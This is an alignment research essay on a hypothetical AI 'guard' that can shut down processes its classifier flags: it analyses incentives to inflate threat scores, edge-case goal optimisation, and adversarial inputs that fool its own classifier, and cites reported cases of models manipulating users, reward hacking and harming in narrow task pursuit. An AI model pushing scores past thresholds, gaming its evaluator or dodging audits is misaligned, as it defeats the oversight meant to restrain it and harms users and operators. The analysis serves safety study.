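Suppose the guard is penalized *H* for every harmless process it shuts down. If it knows a process is harmless, it has no reason to push it over the line when *H* is at least *G*. If it knows only that 15 of the 17 processes in the band are harmless, *H* has to be slightly higher, about 1.13 when *G* = 1, for the expected penalty to cancel the gain.

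A guard that is penalized for its errors and knows more than the classifier may improve on it. It would push the two hostile processes over the threshold and leave the 15 harmless ones alone. It would also leave the five false positives running, since it is allowed but not required to shut them down. All 20 of the resulting shutdowns would be correct. The ability to influence the score is therefore not harmful in itself. But this assumes that somebody finds out which shutdowns were mistakes, and it is hard to show that a process was harmless once it has stopped running.

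### When a guard has reason to control its own classifier

The first two conditions have a close counterpart in causal incentive analysis, which uses a diagram to work out what an agent has reason to influence. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses diagrams in which an arrow runs from each variable to those it directly affects. One node represents the agent's decision, one or more represent its utility (what it is trying to maximise), and others represent everything in between.

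They say that an agent has an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable *X* if controlling *X* is a means of getting utility. The formal test imagines that *X* takes the value it would have had under some other decision *d*, while everything else follows from the agent's actual decision. There is an incentive if, for every optimal way of acting,

E[*U* with *X* as under *d*] ≠ E[*U*],

where *U* is the agent's utility and E its expected value, given what the agent knows when it decides.

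For the process that scores 0.75, with *G* = 1 and *k* = 10, extra scans reduce the guard's utility by 0.5 but raise the score to 0.80, which leaves the guard with a net gain of 0.5. If the guard ran the same scans but the score stayed at 0.75, its value without them, the guard would get no permission and lose 0.5. The guard has a control incentive on the score because its utility depends on how the scans change the score.

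Everitt and colleagues also prove a simple criterion for diagrams with one decision. A diagram allows a control incentive on *X* if and only if some path of arrows runs from the decision through *X* to the utility. On the cluster, the path is

scans → threat score → permission → shutdown → free capacity → speed of the guard's jobs.

If someone else collects the evidence and the guard can't affect it, the scans no longer affect the score. If the operators reserve the freed capacity for users, none of it goes to the guard's jobs. Either change removes this incentive, though credit for stopped attacks could create another.

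The criterion also separates what would be useful to control from what the agent can control. The guard would benefit from a lower threshold. But if the operators fix the threshold and the guard cannot affect it, no path leads from the guard's decision to the threshold, so the guard has no incentive to control it. If the guard advises the operators on where to set the threshold, there is a path.

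Penalizing the guard for its errors adds a path from the shutdown to the penalty and on to the guard's utility, but leaves the original path in place. The diagram therefore still allows a control incentive on the score, and this is correct because the guard still has reason to raise the scores of real attackers. The penalty changes which scores are worth raising. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't compare the strength of different incentives, so it can't show whether a penalty is large enough. A path also shows only that an incentive is possible, whereas the absence of one is much more informative, provided the diagram is correct.

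Their main example is a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. It has a control incentive on users' opinions, because people with stronger emotions may click more predictably. Its designers could remove that incentive by rewarding it instead for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original preferences. The system would still have reason to influence the predicted clicks, as they intend. But the predictions must be based on the user's preferences before the recommendations. Otherwise, changing the user's opinions could change the predictions, and the system would again have an incentive to do so.

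A guard can also raise threat scores without having an incentive to. Suppose its own jobs clog the network, so other programs keep retrying their file requests and look more suspicious. If the guard gains nothing from permission, the higher scores are a side effect, and the test above finds no incentive. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) bases an approach to safe design on this distinction. It calls part of the world "delicate" if it is easy to influence for the worse and people find it hard to say what they want for it. The approach tries to remove the agent's incentive to control that part while allowing side effects. This is safe only if the delicate part is stable enough to withstand them. A threat score might not be, because a clogged network could push a harmless process from 0.79 to 0.80.

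### Training without intention

An incentive can shape the guard's behaviour through training alone, even if the guard doesn't know what it is doing, as long as training strengthens whatever happened to come before a reward.

Suppose a guard in training happens to run a long scan on 1 percent of the processes that score between 0.7 and 0.8. The long scan picks up more activity and lifts the score over the threshold. If the processes are spread evenly across the band, the scan reduces reward by 0.5 on average and adds 1. Skipping it leaves reward unchanged, so the long scan has an average advantage of 0.5. Suppose also that each round of training multiplies the odds of a habit by e^(0.2 × advantage), here about 1.105. The odds of a long scan start at 1 to 99, become even after about 46 rounds, and reach 99 to 1 after about 92. The guard never needs to represent the threshold or the fact that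 the scan moves a process across it.

Shutdowns can also feed back into the classifier. If the operators file every process the guard shut down as a confirmed threat and retrain on those records, then at *G* = 1 half of the 40 new "threats" are harmless programs. The next classifier will probably give similar programs higher scores from the start, so the guard will need less effort to push them over the line.

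*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) calls an incentive for a behaviour *present* if the behaviour would improve performance, *revealed* if the training method would lead the learner to it given enough capacity and experience, and *pursued* if the learner does it. On the cluster, the incentive is present as soon as the three conditions hold. A guard that learned only to copy labels in a fixed dataset might never discover it, but one rewarded for the results of its shutdowns probably would.

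In one experiment, a learner had to predict two random numbers that averaged zero, so the best prediction for the current round was zero for both. But predicting more than 0.5 for one of them made the other easier to predict in later rounds. Learners mostly didn't use this trick under ordinary training. The researchers then added an outer loop that trained several learners side by side and regularly replaced the worst with copies of the best. Learners now often used the trick, although the measure of performance was the same. Changing the training method can therefore lead learners to act on an incentive that already existed.

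Later work found something similar in language models. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, used reinforcement learning to train models to get positive feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2 percent of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify them and behaved appropriately with everyone else. This looks much like the guard at *G* = 1, which treats 17 processes in 1,000 differently and the other 983 correctly, or at least as the classifier scored them. Because the models were persuading simulated users rather than moving a threat score, the experiment supports the general mechanism more than this particular case.

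FAR.AI's essay makes the same point about intention, noting that a helper model's "adversary" might just be the training procedure that adjusts the main system's parameters.

### Deliberate planning

A guard that plans can reach the same result without practice, even on the first unfamiliar process it meets. It predicts how each available action would affect the score, works out that a scan would lower the score by 0.5 but make a gain of 1 possible, and runs the scan. It can also avoid cases that the operators are likely to check.

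We can ask whether such a guard *intends* to raise the score in terms of its behaviour. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes that an agent intends an outcome if another action would be just as good for the agent, were that action also guaranteed to bring about the outcome. For example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He intends to get the money, because he would no longer want to start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway. But he would still start the fire if Alice's car were going to burn anyway, so he doesn't intend to destroy it.

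Suppose the weather simulation would score 0.80 whether or not the guard scanned it. If the guard would then skip the scan, it was scanning to raise the score. If it would still scan, perhaps to look for stolen files, the higher score was a side effect.

Ward and colleagues show that intention, as they define it, has the same graphical criterion as the control incentive, except that the criterion applies to the agent's own model of the world. If that model contains no link between scans and scores, the guard doesn't intend to raise the score, even if years of training have made it scan exactly the processes where scanning raises it.

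Changing the payoff without retraining might show whether a guard is pushing unclear cases over the line from habit or as part of a plan. If the operators tell the guard that the capacity it frees will now go to someone else, a planner that believes them should stop at once, while a guard with only a trained habit would continue until further training weakened the habit. Many real systems probably combine the two, since training can also reinforce a tendency to plan.

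### Error, a badly set threshold, drift or pressure

A high number of false positives can have causes other than an agent pushing unclear cases over the line. The classifier may just be inaccurate; at *G* = 0 it still flags five harmless processes. The operators may have set the threshold too low. Or the cluster may have changed since training, for instance because a new version of a popular library makes every program open more files. Krueger and colleagues distinguish this kind of drift from a change that the learner itself causes. If a program learned to predict car crashes from summer data and is then used on snowy roads, it did not cause the change.

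Pressure leaves a distinctive pattern in the scores. At *G* = 1, the 17 processes that started between 0.7 and 0.8 all end up at 0.80, leaving a gap just below the threshold and a cluster at it. An honest guard with a threshold of 0.7 would flag the same 40 processes, but their scores would not change. Drift would shift scores all along the scale without gathering them at 0.80.

Economists use patterns like this to detect manipulated records. *Racial Disparities in Federal Sentencing* (Tuttle, 2025) examines about 50,000 federal crack-cocaine cases in the United States. In 2010 Congress raised the amount that triggers a ten-year minimum sentence from 50 to 280 grams. Before then, about 0.5 percent of cases had a recorded amount between 280 and 290 grams. Afterwards the share was 3.3 percentage points higher, and the increase was over 2.5 times as large for Black and Hispanic defendants as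 for white ones. Prosecutors can influence the recorded amount because it may include drugs that the police never seized, such as amounts reported by an informant.

Most of the extra cases at 280 grams seem to have come from below the new threshold, although the estimate is imprecise. This counts against the innocent explanation that prosecutors had evidence of much larger amounts and stopped at 280 grams because that was enough. Tuttle found no cluster at 280 grams in records of drug seizures, so a change in offenders' or police behaviour is an unlikely cause. About 20 to 30 percent of prosecutors accounted for the pattern. It weakened after the Supreme Court tightened the standard of proof in 2013, as one would expect if the ruling made it harder to push a case over the threshold.

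Misclassification caused by pressure should also depend on the size of the gain, unlike honest error or drift. Since 2003, German hospitals have received more money for newborns below certain weights. Jürges and Köberlein (2015) report in *What explains DRG upcoding in neonatology?* that recording 1,490 grams instead of 1,510 was worth about 13,500 euros. In 2008 hospitals recorded 742 babies between 1,480 and 1,499 grams and only 65 between 1,500 and 1,519. There was also drift, since low birth weights were becoming more common, probably in part because of more multiple births after in vitro fertilisation. But that can't explain a sharp drop at 1,500 grams. Jürges and Köberlein found no such change at weights where the payment stayed the same, or among stillborn babies, whose recorded weight didn't affect the payment.

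Jürges and Köberlein compared the thresholds from 1,000 grams upwards and found more false recording where the payment jumped more. The link was much weaker when they followed the same thresholds over time. The formula also doesn't fully explain the staff's behaviour. They were more likely to record a few grams less for babies who would need longer and more expensive care, perhaps because the extra money then seemed fairer. If so, *k* may be lower when a push feels justified.

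On the cluster, the operators could run a similar test by varying how much capacity the guard gains from a shutdown while keeping the classifier and threshold fixed. If the guard flags more processes when it gains more, honest error is a poor explanation. It would also help to compare the final scores with scores from evidence the guard had no part in collecting, much as the seizure records helped. The absence of a pile-up of scores at the threshold would be weaker evidence that nothing is wrong, because a guard that habitually runs long scans may overshoot by different amounts, and one that plans for inspections has a reason to spread its scores out.

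## Edge instantiation: the extreme cases that a threat-fighting goal selects

A guard not only influences threat scores but also chooses which threats to fight and how. Under a goal that sounds sensible, the strangest of these choices can score highest. *Edge instantiation*, an article in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, names this tendency. The solution that maximises a goal tends to lie at an extreme of what is possible, where people may no longer recognise it as what they asked for.

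### Why the best score is often at an extreme

Bill Hibbard wanted AI systems to make humans happy, and once suggested giving them the goal of making humans smile, which they could learn from pictures of smiling people. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that a powerful enough system would instead fill the reachable universe with microscopic smiley faces. If the system has an amount of matter *M* and each face takes *m*, it can make *M*/*m* faces, so the count is highest when *m* is as small as possible. Maximising the number of smiles reliably selects an odd case, which an ambiguous instruction alone would not do, because a random pick from everything that resembles a smile might be odd or normal.

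Russell (2014) writes in *Of myths and moonshine* that when a system optimises a function of *n* variables but the objective depends on only *k* of them, it will often set the others to extreme values. Suppose a guard's operators score it only on safety, and each hour that a user spends offline adds 0.001 points. Being online has no value in the score, so nothing outweighs this small gain, and the guard keeps the user offline all day. This does not happen to every variable, because one that has no effect on the score can stay where it is. But many of the things people care about do affect the score, because they use up resources or get in the way of something.

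### Blocking one strategy at a time

Arbital's second example is a version of the sorcerer's apprentice. An agent has to fill a cauldron, which takes four buckets of water, but it floods the workplace because 4,000 buckets score higher than four under its goal. The programmers then forbid it from moving more than 50 kilograms of material. The agent uses its 50 kilograms to build other agents, which build more agents that flood the workplace.

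Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes the pattern behind this failure. If designers penalise the highest-scoring plan, the next best plan is often the most similar one that avoids the penalty. In the article's main example, an AI that maximises human happiness plans to give people heroin. When the programmers penalise heroin, it turns to cocaine, and when they penalise every prohibited drug, it looks for a new one. When they forbid it from forcibly drugging people, it considers building a separate machine to do it, then paying humans to do it, then advertising heroin. After each patch, the AI behaves well until it becomes capable enough to find the next option.

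The article gives three preconditions: the AI searches for whatever achieves its goal, it has too many options for anyone to list, and it has no exact definition of what people value in that domain. Noughts and crosses fails the second condition, since a programmer who forbids the centre square can check that no other square has the same effect. A guard on the computing cluster meets all three because it looks for ways to free capacity, it can influence other processes in countless ways, and its classifier only approximates what people mean by a threat. Businesses do something similar when a law bans a profitable practice and they switch to a variant that barely complies.

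In the comments, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano doubted that anyone would build a system that maximises one thing minus an ad hoc penalty for another, because the design looks "totally doomed". The article's author suspected that the alternatives Christiano favoured would also maximise something at some stage. Christiano is probably right about the design, but a guard with jobs of its own and a rule about when it may use force comes close to it.

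### Stopping as many threats as possible

Suppose the operators tell the guard to neutralise as many threats as possible and give it 100 hours of computing time. Removing a skilled intruder takes 50 hours, removing a common virus takes 5, and stopping a forgotten script that keeps guessing at one old password takes half an hour. The guard can stop two intruders, 20 viruses or 200 scripts. The goal depends only on the number of threats stopped, not on how much harm each could do, so the guard picks the weakest and most isolated things that still score above the threshold. The harm each target could do ends up as small as possible, as the size of a smile did.

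Manufacturing threats may take the guard even less time. If it needs only six minutes to leave a private file unprotected as bait and catch a program opening it, its time budget covers 1,000 threats. A worm that copies itself is also useful to the guard, which can delete the copies and leave the original running to make more.

Harmless programs are probably among the easiest to shut down, because they don't hide, resist or restart themselves. Of the 23 processes that the cluster's classifier flagged without any optimization pressure, five were harmless and 18 were hostile. A guard that can shut down only five processes and picks the easiest might shut down exactly the five harmless ones, without having to raise any process's score.

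The operators could instead reward the guard for the harm it prevents. If the intruder would expose 10,000 files, the virus 100 and the script one, the guard prevents 200 exposures per hour of work on the intruder, 20 on the virus and two on the script. It now goes after the intruder, which is an improvement. But the new goal favours the cases with the highest estimated harm, and these tend to include overestimates. This selection effect is known as the optimizer's curse.

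### Preventing every violation

A guard could instead try to minimise the chance that anyone violates a boundary at all. Suppose it protects a million people, each of whom has an independent one-in-a-million chance of committing a violation in a given year. The chance of a year without violations is

(1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ *e*^(−1) ≈ 0.37.

If the guard can restrain people perfectly, each person it restrains lowers the exponent by one.

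| People restrained | Chance of a year without violations | The same chance if restraints count as violations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 37% |
| 500,000 | 61% | 0% |
| 900,000 | 90% | 0% |
| 990,000 | 99% | 0% |
| 1,000,000 | 100% | 0% |

If restraints don't count against a plan, the best plan is to restrain everybody. As Arbital puts it, optimizing for as much human safety as possible "will drive human freedom to zero". On average, only 0.9 of the 900,000 people in the third row would have committed a violation that year, so in that group the guard restrains a million people for each violation it prevents.

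Counting the guard's own restraints as violations reverses the answer. A single restraint now makes a violation certain, so the guard should restrain nobody and accept the 37 percent. It also has no reason to use force against an attacker who is about to strike, since a violation will occur that year either way.

A goal that adds up the size of all violations gives more sensible results. If a person has probability *p* of doing harm *h*, and restraining them does harm *r*, the guard should restrain them when *ph* > *r*. For someone with a one-in-a-million chance, the harm would have to be over a million times as bad as the restraint. For someone who is 90 percent likely to attack, the restraint only has to be less than 90 percent as bad as the attack. (Under davidad's night-watchman function, which looks only at the worst-off citizen, mildly restraining everyone costs no more than mildly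 restraining one person.)

The defense permission changes the count by allowing force against threats, so restraining a threat isn't counted, but restraining anyone else still is. A person with a one-in-a-million chance of doing harm should score far below any reasonable threshold, and as long as the classifier scores such people correctly, the guard leaves nearly everyone alone. But when the classifier scores a person above the threshold, restraining that person no longer rules out a clean year and instead makes one more likely.

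Reclassifying one person raises the chance of a clean year by about 0.0000004, which would rarely justify the effort. Reclassifying 900,000 people at once raises it by 0.54. This goal therefore favors broadening the category of threats much more than reclassifying people one at a time. For example, the guard might gain a great deal if the classifier began to treat owning a kitchen knife as strong evidence of danger.

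### Doing the job, with force only on threats

The third goal, that the guard should get its own jobs done and use force only on threats, sounds the most moderate. Suppose a password thief on the cluster scores 0.97 and occupies one machine, while the student's weather simulation scores 0.75 and occupies 40. Shutting down the thief frees one machine. Shutting down the simulation frees 40, but the guard must first raise the simulation's score to 0.80, which might use up the equivalent of one machine. If the guard has time for only one of these, its goal favours shutting down the simulation by 39 to 1.

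The guard gains nothing by going past 0.80, so the evidence in the plans it ranks highest is only as strong as the rule requires. The operators probably didn't expect this when they chose the threshold. Of the 18 attackers that the classifier flagged without any pressure, 12 scored above 0.9, so a typical justified shutdown cleared the threshold by a comfortable margin.

Each patch to the rule would probably lead the guard to a similar strategy that the patch doesn't cover. If the operators forbid long scans of processes below the threshold, the guard can run several short ones. If they cap the total scanning time, it can schedule its own jobs so that the simulation has to keep retrying its file requests. Raising the threshold to 0.9 would put some processes out of reach, but the guard would then aim for 0.9, and the classifier would miss more real attackers.

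### What the argument assumes

Arbital names two premises. The first is the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. If so, greater ability would not by itself make a system aim at what its designers meant. A capable guard could predict that no human would call the weather simulation a threat and still shut it down, because the score determines what it is permitted to shut down. The thesis is about what is possible, so training might still produce systems that care about what people mean. If davidad is right that leading language models have learned what it means to be good, edge instantiation should be less common in practice than the thesis allows.

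The second premise is that human values are complex. If they were simple, designers could write them down in full, and the highest-scoring plan would be the best one. The premise still has wide support among researchers, though that support doesn't show it is true. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) puts the difficulty of specifying values first in its list of core problems, which it bases on an earlier list by davidad, and counts 24 research agendas that address it. A guard needs only the part of human values that bears on force, but even that part includes consent, baselines and acceptable risk, so the premise probably holds for guards too.

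The guard also needs enough options to reach the extremes. Arbital warns that a system with few options may find only normal-looking solutions, then switch to extreme ones when it gains more options. A guard that can only shut down flagged processes might pass every test and start pushing scores only after the operators let it schedule scans.

### Settling for good enough

Satisficing, which means accepting any result that is good enough instead of seeking the best, doesn't solve this problem if the agent still maximises expected utility. In the cauldron example, the programmers could assign a utility of 1 if the cauldron holds at least four buckets of water and 0 otherwise. The agent would still build helpers to keep refilling the cauldron if this raised the probability of success from 99.9 to 99.99 percent. The goal of preventing every violation has the same form, since a year either contains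 a violation or doesn't, and the guard goes to extremes to raise the probability of a year without one.

Stuart Armstrong, in *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, considers an AI that should keep some quantity *v* at an ordinary target *T*, such as 15 widgets. If its utility is −(*v* − *T*)², its expected utility is

−var(*v*) − (E[*v*] − *T*)².

The AI can handle the second term by doing its job normally. It can improve the first term only by making the outcome unusually predictable, so it gains by controlling anything that might interfere.

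The same formula applies to the guard. Suppose its operators want only to keep violations at their usual level of one a year, so *T* = 1. With a million unrestrained people, the mean and variance of the number of violations are both about 1, which gives an expected utility of −1. If the guard restrains half of them, both fall to 0.5 and the utility rises to −0.5 − 0.25 = −0.75. The guard therefore still gains by restraining half a million people, even though the target matches the status quo. It would get the highest utility by arranging for exactly one violation every year.

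Satisficing could also apply to the choice of plan, so that the guard accepts any plan whose expected utility is high enough. If the guard requires at least a 90 percent chance of a year without violations, and restraint is its only tool, even the mildest acceptable plan restrains about 895,000 people. If it requires only 35 percent, doing nothing is acceptable, but so is restraining everyone. A guard that considers doing nothing first and stops there would be harmless. But according to Arbital, another stage of the search might rank the acceptable plans, for instance by how little disk space they need, and happen to put an extreme one first. Building a second agent that does maximise might also count as good enough. Researchers have long argued about this, including in Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) and Alex Turner's *Satisficers Tend To Seek Power* (2021), both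 listed on LessWrong's *Satisficer* page.

Arbital sees three other ways out, none of which it considers solved:

- A limited optimizer would find only plans that people consider normal, at every stage of its search. (Quantilization, which picks at random among the better of a set of ordinary plans, is one attempt.) Nobody knows how to make an instruction like "don't try so hard" apply to every part of an agent and to any agent it builds.
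- A low-impact agent would avoid plans that change the world a lot. This should rule out restraining a million people, but shutting down one student's simulation has a small impact and might well pass.
- An agent with full coverage would value everything its designers care about, including freedom, so no important variable would be free to go to an extreme. This requires designers to solve the problem that boundaries were supposed to let them postpone.

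### Whether language models behave this way

Present language models often don't look like maximisers. They learn from human writing, which mostly describes ordinary ways of doing things, so they may produce ordinary plans by default. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, provide evidence for a related objection. They ran models many times on the same tasks and split the error into two parts:

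error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the part of a model's error that stays the same from run to run, and variance is the part that changes. A guard that wrongly shuts down the weather simulation in every run shows bias, as edge instantiation would predict, while one that does so only occasionally shows mostly variance. Hägele and colleagues tested models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini on science, coding and safety questions. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. They conclude that failures of advanced AI are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

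However, variance can make up a large share of a model's error even when the variance itself is small. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026) notes that a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as highly "incoherent" even though it rarely fails. In a reply, the research team agreed that the term had caused confusion and that some of the writing had overstated the implications for alignment.

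The objection is also limited in scope, because Hägele and colleagues believe that their tasks involved no meaningful gap between the objective and what people intended. They worry that when designers specify an objective badly, the resulting bias would come to dominate as models improve and other errors shrink. A guard that gains capacity from each shutdown has a badly specified objective.

Some language models go to extremes even when they have no reason to. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) gave two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, simple control tasks of 100 steps. Both mostly succeeded at keeping one quantity near its target. With two quantities, they often began well and then drove one far too high. In one run, GPT-4o mini left a quantity almost 11,000 units above its target of 100. Overshooting lowered the models' reward, so this was not edge instantiation,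 in which the extreme solution scores best. But it shows that a language model can abandon a bounded goal that it seems to understand. Both models are old and weak by late 2026 standards.

In an account that Micael reposted in *AI trying to play Minecraft*, another old model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, behaved more like the guard. The X user repligate describes asking it to protect the players in a shared game. The model teleported from player to player every few seconds, looked for threats and killed them. When someone told it to protect repligate, it also tried to wall repligate in with blocks, and its code adjusted when repligate ran away. The monsters were no longer a danger, but the goal did not include the player's freedom of movement. The model may simply have had a poor view of what it was doing, and behaviour in a game may not carry over to serious work. In another Minecraft experiment,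 *Detecting AI agent failure modes in simulations*, an agent affected areas outside its zone and crashed the game, but its prompt had told it to produce as many diamonds as possible.

More recent evidence comes from stronger models. In a September 2026 assessment of its models' conduct in cybersecurity exercises, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, found that the models repeatedly interpreted evidence selectively in ways that justified what they were doing, and were repeatedly willing to cause harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. They showed no sign of goals beyond the task. This behavior resembles the third goal, under which a guard gets on with its job by finding enough evidence of a threat.

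Anthropic could not find a single root cause. The biased reasoning did not become more common during training runs, which is evidence against training having directly rewarded it, and newer models show less of it. Anthropic also thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. This is less reassuring about guards, because their ordinary work would look a lot like a cybersecurity exercise. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from August 2026, notes that these exercises create selection pressure towards persistence and working around obstacles.

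## Inputs that fool the agent's own threat classifier

Edge instantiation leads a guard to make strange choices among cases that actually fit its goal. A guard can also gain permission to use force when its classifier mistakenly gives a harmless process a high score. Such mistakes may be very rare among cases that arise by chance, but a guard that benefits from them has a reason to search for them, and searching can make them common among the cases it encounters.

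### Searching for an evaluator's errors

Some alignment researchers have made a general argument out of this. It concerns agents in which one part proposes plans, an evaluator rates them, and the agent carries out the plan with the highest rating. The argument has three premises:

1. The agent chooses by the rating itself, whatever the rating is meant to measure.
2. The evaluator makes mistakes, and it rates some bad plans above every good one.
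3. The agent searches widely enough to come across some of those plans.

If all three hold, the agent will carry out a bad plan that the evaluator overrates. A wider search makes this worse because it finds plans that the evaluator overrates by more.

Imagine a schoolboy whose only aim is for his mother to rate his plans highly. At first he studies, because she approves of studying. As he gets to know her, he notices that she unknowingly rates a plan higher if it keeps him near a teacher she likes, so he studies a little less. If he became far cleverer than her, he would look for whatever words produce the highest rating. A boy who wanted to do well at school would have no reason to exploit her ratings like this.

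The second premise is easy to accept for threat classifiers, since their training examples leave out most unusual combinations of measurements. It also doesn't depend on how complicated the goal is, since an evaluator that only had to recognise diamonds would still overrate some convincing fakes. Whether the third premise holds depends on how capable the agent is and how many options it has, but most of the dispute is about the first premise.

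Each plan the guard on the computing cluster makes includes how to present a process to the classifier. The guard may be able to choose when and for how long to measure the process, which logs to attach, and what else is running at the time. Each choice gives the classifier a slightly different input, and some of these inputs may be adversarial, meaning that the classifier misjudges them.

Fooling the classifier with chosen inputs differs from tampering with it. A guard could tamper by editing the model's parameters, lowering the threshold in a settings file or overwriting the recorded score. Operators can make all of that difficult with ordinary security, such as running the classifier on a machine the guard can't write to. These measures don't stop the guard from choosing inputs that the classifier gets wrong. The classifier still runs as designed, so an auditor who checked the code would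 find no fault in it.

### The optimizer's curse in numbers

Suppose a harmless backup job has an average threat score of 0.50. Its score varies with the way the guard presents it, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.10. The threshold is 0.80, three standard deviations above the average, so a single presentation crosses it with a probability of only 0.13 percent. If the guard tries *N* independent presentations and submits the one with the highest score, the probability that it gets permission is

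1 − (1 − 0.00135)^*N*.

| Presentations tried | Chance that at least one crosses | Average of the highest score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13% | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1.3% | 0.65 |
| 100 | 13% | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 74% | 0.82 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 0.89 |

The backup job is the same in every row. This is the optimizer's curse: the option that looks best out of many tends to be one that the evaluator overrates. *Search or Scoring?* (2026), which studies planners that predict outcomes from images, gives a rule of thumb for options that hardly differ in reality. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve with standard deviation *σ*, the chosen option looks better than it is by about

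*σ*√(2 log *N*),

where log is the natural logarithm. For 1,000 presentations of the backup job this gives 0.37, somewhat above the exact average of 0.32.

The formula also shows a limit to the curse. Going from 1,000 presentations to 10,000 raises the highest score by only about 0.06. A process with an average score of 0.30 is five standard deviations below the threshold, so the guard would need about 2.4 million presentations for an even chance of pushing its score over the threshold. If errors are like this, the curse mainly affects cases that start fairly close to the threshold.

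The presentations may not be independent, since they all describe the same job. The guard can't select for an error that affects all of them equally. If such errors accounted for half the variance in the score, the chance of crossing in 1,000 tries would fall from 74 percent to about 17 percent, which is still around 125 times the chance for a single presentation.

Measuring the job many times is harmless if the guard reports the average, which for 1,000 independent presentations would almost always lie within 0.01 of 0.50. The problem comes from reporting the highest score. A standard remedy is to lower very high estimates, using prior knowledge of how common real threats are and how noisy the scores are. This works only as well as that knowledge, and a wide search will tend to find cases where the knowledge is wrong. A guard that gains from permission also has no reason to apply the correction,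 so the operators would have to apply it, and they would need to know how many presentations the guard had tried.

### Fooling a model through ordinary behaviour

The most familiar adversarial inputs are photographs with a few pixels altered so that a model mislabels them. An attacker might be unable to edit a guard's data like this, but *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis et al., 2019) showed that the attacker may not need to.

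Gleave and colleagues used simulated two-player games between humanoid robots. In one game, a runner tries to cross a line and a blocker tries to stop it. The runner had learned by playing against earlier versions of its opponent for hundreds of millions of steps, and an ordinary blocker beat it 47 percent of the time. The researchers kept the runner fixed and trained a new blocker against it, using less than 3 percent as many steps. The new blocker won 86 percent of games without ever standing up. It lay on the ground in contorted positions. The runner could have run past, but it failed because it saw the blocker in those positions.

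To confirm that seeing the blocker caused the runner's losses, the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner. As expected, the runner then did worse against an ordinary blocker, losing 78 percent of games, but it won 99 percent against the blocker on the ground. Strange behaviour alone was not enough to beat the runner, since blockers that moved at random or lay still won less than 1 percent of the time. Training had found particular positions that the runner misjudged, without anyone editing what the runner saw.

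The method worked less well when the attacker had less freedom. In a sumo game, where a player loses by falling over, the trained attackers could only kneel, and they did worse than ordinary opponents against two of the three victims. Gleave and colleagues also found that four-legged robots, which have fewer joints to observe, were much harder to fool than humanoids. A guard that can vary only the length of a scan would probably find fewer adversarial inputs than one that also controls the network and the schedule.

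*Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Peng, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) later extended this kind of attack to settings with many parties. Its attacks on a learned policy in a driving simulator used neutral agents, so the attacker doesn't have to be the victim's opponent.

A guard is well placed to do something similar. It could slow the network to make the weather simulation look suspicious, and every record of the simulation's behaviour would still be genuine. The attackers that Gleave and colleagues trained could observe their victim's responses without limit, and a guard that runs its classifier all day has the same advantage. The main difference is that the guard would be fooling its own classifier, which is supposed to restrain it.

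### Whether an agent would search this way

The researchers who argue that agents search for their evaluators' errors don't think every capable agent would do so. They blame a design in which the rating is the agent's whole goal. An agent that wanted diamonds would use its predictions to get diamonds. It could foresee that searching for plans that fool those predictions would leave it with fewer diamonds, so it would avoid such plans. People seem to behave like this. Someone choosing between three projects may misjudge one because of a bad mood, but they don't seek out the most persuasive pitch possible and then decide to believe it.

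On this view, an agent's values have to be right in ordinary situations and strong enough to steer the agent away from unusual ones, but they don't have to give the right answer for every conceivable input. A guard that cared about protecting users would treat a sudden threat score of 0.82 for a backup job as a reason to check again.

Critics object that avoiding deceptive plans requires some way to recognise them, which may be a large part of the original problem. They also argue that training can pass an evaluator's flaws on to the agent. Suppose the evaluator slightly overvalues blue diamonds. Training then strengthens whatever led the agent to blue ones, and an agent that later finds a tin of blue paint might start painting diamonds. Defenders answer that training strengthens only what the agent did during training. An agent that never painted a diamond has therefore learned no attraction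 to paint, even if the evaluator would have rated painted diamonds highly.

A further objection is that if agents that search through every option they can find outperform agents that limit their search, developers will have a reason to build the former. Defenders reply that an unrestricted search is wasteful, because the agent has to put effort into protecting itself against its own deceptive plans. This reply is fairly convincing when success means getting real diamonds, because an agent that fools itself ends up with fakes. It is much weaker for the guard, which gets real computing capacity when it fools its classifier.

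The defense permission creates a related problem for the whole defense, because the guard needs a high threat score before it may do what it already wants to do. If it values finishing its own jobs, it loses nothing when that high score is wrong. Good values would protect the backup job only if they included concern for harmless processes, and a guard that reliably had this concern would hardly need a classifier to restrain it.

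### Experiments with planning

An early experiment used the search for errors as a way to correct them. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, trained a reward model that was itself a classifier. It estimated the probability that a user would call each step good, neutral or unsafe, and the agent's predicted reward was

*p*(good)·*R*(good) + *p*(neutral)·*R*(neutral) + *p*(unsafe)·*R*(unsafe),

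where each *R* is a fixed number. An agent that maximises this sum is drawn to steps that the classifier calls good, whether or not they are. Reddy and colleagues accordingly described reward hacking as seeking out the classifier's false positives. In their case these are bad or neutral steps that the classifier labels good.

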